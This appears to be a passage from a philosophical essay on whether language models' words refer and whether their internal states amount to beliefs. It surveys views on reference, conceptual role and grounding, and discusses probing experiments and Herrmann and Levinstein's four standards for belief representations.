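On this view, structural evidence is irrelevant to what ordinary names refer to. A model with a scrambled internal map could still refer to Lyon, just as a person with no sense of direction can. The view also makes error easy to explain. "Reno lies east of Los Angeles" is false because "Reno" refers to Reno whatever the model's internal map is like. If the best-fitting structure determined reference, the same sentence might be a true statement about somewhere else.

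Gary Ostertag and others have questioned whether a model can join the chain. In Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, and it is unclear whether language models have intentions. Millière and Buckner describe several replies:

- Steffen Koch argues that the design of the models does the job of the intention, because they are built to continue past patterns of use.
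- Jessica Pepp drops the requirement. She points to children and to people who refer to something involuntarily, and argues that mechanical repetition can pass on a reference.
- Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to cultural technologies whose output gets its meaning from the human text behind it.
- Emma Borg holds that a model's sentences have the meaning that the community gives them, although the model itself lacks the kind of intentionality that agency or conscious understanding requires.

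An internalist, who thinks that meaning depends on what goes on inside the speaker, can accept much of this and still object that it answers a different question. A photocopier also produces copies of "Lyon" that refer to Lyon. If a model's words refer in the same way, we have learned only about English, not about the model. The internalist wants to know whether the model means anything by the word, and its internal states matter to that question.

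Bender and Koller distinguish conventional meaning from communicative intent. Membership of a community might give a model's sentences conventional meaning even without communicative intent. Someone could therefore accept that the printed sentence about Reno is false without accepting that the model understood it.

New names are harder for the historical account because they have no earlier uses from which to inherit a reference. Lederman and Mahowald note that a language model can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent names for its parts. They suggest that we can attribute intentions to the model if that is the most practical way to explain its behaviour. Pepp instead suggests a simpler ability to have a particular object in mind. If she is right, experiments on internal states become relevant again, because researchers would want to find a state that singles out the part of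 the picture and affects how the model uses the new name.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Structural evidence matters most if meaning is a word's role among other words and concepts, as Piantadosi and Hill hold. Millière and Buckner note that their examples include "justice" and "perpetual motion machine". Someone can know that a perpetual motion machine would run for ever without fuel, and that it is physically impossible, even though none has ever existed. A model might learn such connections between concepts from text alone.

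If this is right, comparing how a model and a person arrange concepts is a fairly direct way to compare meanings, provided the relations are of the right kind. "Lyon" can lie near "Marseille" in activation space even if the model draws no conclusions about one city from facts about the other. A better experiment would change a state so that the model places Lyon south of Marseille, then check whether it also places Marseille north of Lyon.

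Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", a finding that language models can handle a statement of the form "A is B" but fail with "B is A". If meaning is conceptual role, this is evidence that models don't have quite the same concepts as people, even if the models' similarity scores are high.

The permutation argument is also a problem for the simplest version of the view. Permuting what words refer to leaves every connection among the words unchanged, so those connections cannot determine reference. Ned Block's version included connections with sensory inputs and actions, which would help link words to things. Millière and Buckner point out that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that reference is less important than philosophers have supposed, but this is easier to accept for a word like "justice" than for a name like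 "Lyon".

### Grounding through training

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière first circulated *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2023. Its title adapts Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" of 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn the language from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese. A language model works with vectors but seems stuck in a similar circle.

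According to Millière and Buckner, the later version of the argument requires the model's states to be linked to the world in two ways. They must carry information about things outside language, which they can get from text that those things helped to cause. They must also have acquired the function of carrying this information. On this view, training on human preferences can give them that function, but training on next-token prediction probably cannot.

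On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent things in the world. A model trained on captioned photographs might learn only which strings go with which patterns of pixels, while a text-only model rewarded in training for factual accuracy might represent the things themselves. In the octopus story, A would then do more good by correcting the octopus's mistakes about coconuts than by sending it a photograph of one. This reverses the natural reading, in which the octopus's trouble is that it cannot see the islands.

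In a passage that Li and colleagues quote, Coelho Mollo and Millière warn against grounding meaning in a structural match alone. On their view, a match becomes relevant if training favoured the model because it exploits that match. The view therefore faces the same worry as Williams's similar account, that human reviewers can reward only what they believe to be true.

Goldstein and Levinstein treat structure as one condition among five. The others are that the model's states carry information about the world, that they affect what it does, that it reasons with them in familiar ways, and that they result from something like selection. They answer the objection that no cat ever caused a state in a language model by saying that cats cause text about cats, and the text shapes the model. They add that a thing need not cause the state that represents it, even indirectly. A falling barometer can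 represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

They claim only that a theory of content can combine structure with other conditions, not that meeting all five conditions settles what a state refers to. On this approach, a structural result is always relevant but never sufficient by itself. Its weight depends on how the conditions interact, which a list does not specify. For instance, a vector might carry information about how people write about Lyon, while its structure matches the city's location. It would then meet one condition with respect to the writing and another with respect to the location.

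### From names to propositions

Even if "Lyon" and "Marseille" refer to the right cities and "north of" refers to the right relation, a list of these words is neither true nor false. "Lyon is north of Marseille" and "Marseille is north of Lyon" contain the same words with the same referents, but only the first is true.

A vector for Reno that encodes a longitude comes closer to being a claim, because it links a city to a location and the link can be wrong. But the model might encode that longitude without treating it as true. If asked to continue a novel in which Reno is a seaport, the model should keep track of a location that it would not give if asked directly where Reno is.

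David Chalmers proposes a programme of "propositional interpretability", which looks inside AI systems for attitudes to whole propositions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues explain his point that talk of "features" hides the difference between representing objects, properties or relations and representing an entire fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A proposition also differs from an attitude to it, since someone can believe that a house is on fire without intending to bring that about. Millière and Buckner add that Chalmers looks for "generalized propositional attitudes", which need not resemble human belief and desire in every way, to avoid deciding whether language models have minds like ours.

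This asks for more than the experiments on maps and colours provide. First, researchers would have to find states that distinguish "Lyon is north of Marseille" from its reverse. A probe that detects only which cities and relation the text mentions could not tell the two apart. Research on how models connect things with their properties may help. Millière and Buckner describe work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that on some tasks models give entities and their attributes abstract vectors that act like matching labels. Suppose a prompt states that Anna lives in Lyon and Ben lives in Lille. If the model uses these labels to connect people with cities, swapping the two cities' labels should make it answer that Anna lives in Lille.

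Researchers would then have to separate the attitude from the proposition. They could put the same false claim about Reno in a novel, a question and a request for a factual report. A state that only encodes the proposition should be present in all three cases, while a state of acceptance should differ between them. Changing the acceptance state should change what the model puts in the factual report, but not how it interprets the novel.

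### Standards for belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief. Each calls for a different kind of test:

| Condition | What it requires | A suitable experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks which statements are true | Decode it for statements whose truth the model could have learned |
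| Coherence | Its values for related statements are consistent | Compare statements with their negations and combinations |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | Fit a probe on geography and test it on arithmetic |
| Use | The model relies on the state | Change the state and check whether the answers change to fit |

According to Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, Herrmann and Levinstein hold that the more fully a state meets these conditions, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like.

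Coherence is a structural condition, because relations among the states have to mirror logical relations among propositions. Let p(s) be the degree to which the model's state marks a statement s as true, from 0 to 1. Coherence requires, for example, that

p(s) + p(not s) = 1, and p(s and t) ≤ p(s).

Some probes that looked successful fail the first requirement badly. Millière and Buckner report that when Levinstein and Herrmann took probes trained to recognise true statements and tested them on the negations of those statements, the probes did worse than chance. The probes had apparently learned something other than truth, perhaps whether a sentence resembled a simple positive statement from Wikipedia. Such a probe might give "Lyon is in France" a score of 0.9 and "Lyon is not in France" a score of 0.8, which add up to 1.7 rather than 1.

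Passing the first requirement is not enough either. Suppose a state marks falsehoods the way a perfectly coherent state marks truths, so that its value is q(s) = 1 − p(s), where p(s) is the coherent state's value. Then q(s) and q(not s) also add up to 1, so negation alone cannot distinguish "true" from "false", much as the square of colours could not distinguish red from green. Statements joined by "and" can, because q(s and t) is greater than or equal to q(s), while in a coherent state p(s and t) is less than or equal to p(s). An experiment on coherence should therefore include more than negations.

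Requiring uniformity helps exclude probes that rely on wording, and the probes Garg re-examined passed a uniformity test. On the requirement of use, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. Marks and Tegmark responded to Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism with new datasets and interventions to test whether the states they found affect the model's output appropriately.

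Accuracy raises the same difficulty as the internal map. A state that marks what most people would accept as true will look accurate on most lists of facts. To distinguish it from a state that marks truth, the list needs statements that are widely believed but false, or true but widely doubted, and the model must have had a chance to learn the facts. The position of Reno is a good candidate because reliable maps and coordinate tables contradict the common belief about it.

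Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, argue that none of the usual methods for measuring a model's degrees of belief is reliable. A model's stated confidence depends partly on randomness in how it generates text. The consistency of its answers over repeated trials depends on settings that the user chooses. The probability it assigns to a word is not the same as its confidence in a proposition, because the probability is divided among the many ways to express that proposition. These problems are a reason to look for beliefs in activations, but a probe's score is not automatically a degree of belief either.

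Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever doubt that such experiments are necessary. They argue that we can see that chatbots answer questions, and that answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions. If so, there is no need to find a vector for each belief, and structural evidence is again irrelevant. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, because they think belief requires stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations, and they find the evidence about those dispositions inconclusive. A model that places Reno east of Los Angeles under one wording and west of it under another may have an internal map without a settled belief.

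Millière and Buckner suggest a way to test where an error comes from, once a theory has specified what would make an internal state correct. Suppose a model prints "Reno lies east of Los Angeles". Researchers could check whether the location they decode for Reno is too far east, correct only its longitude, and ask again. If the model now places Reno to the west, its internal location for Reno probably caused the error. If the answer stays the same, the error probably has another source.
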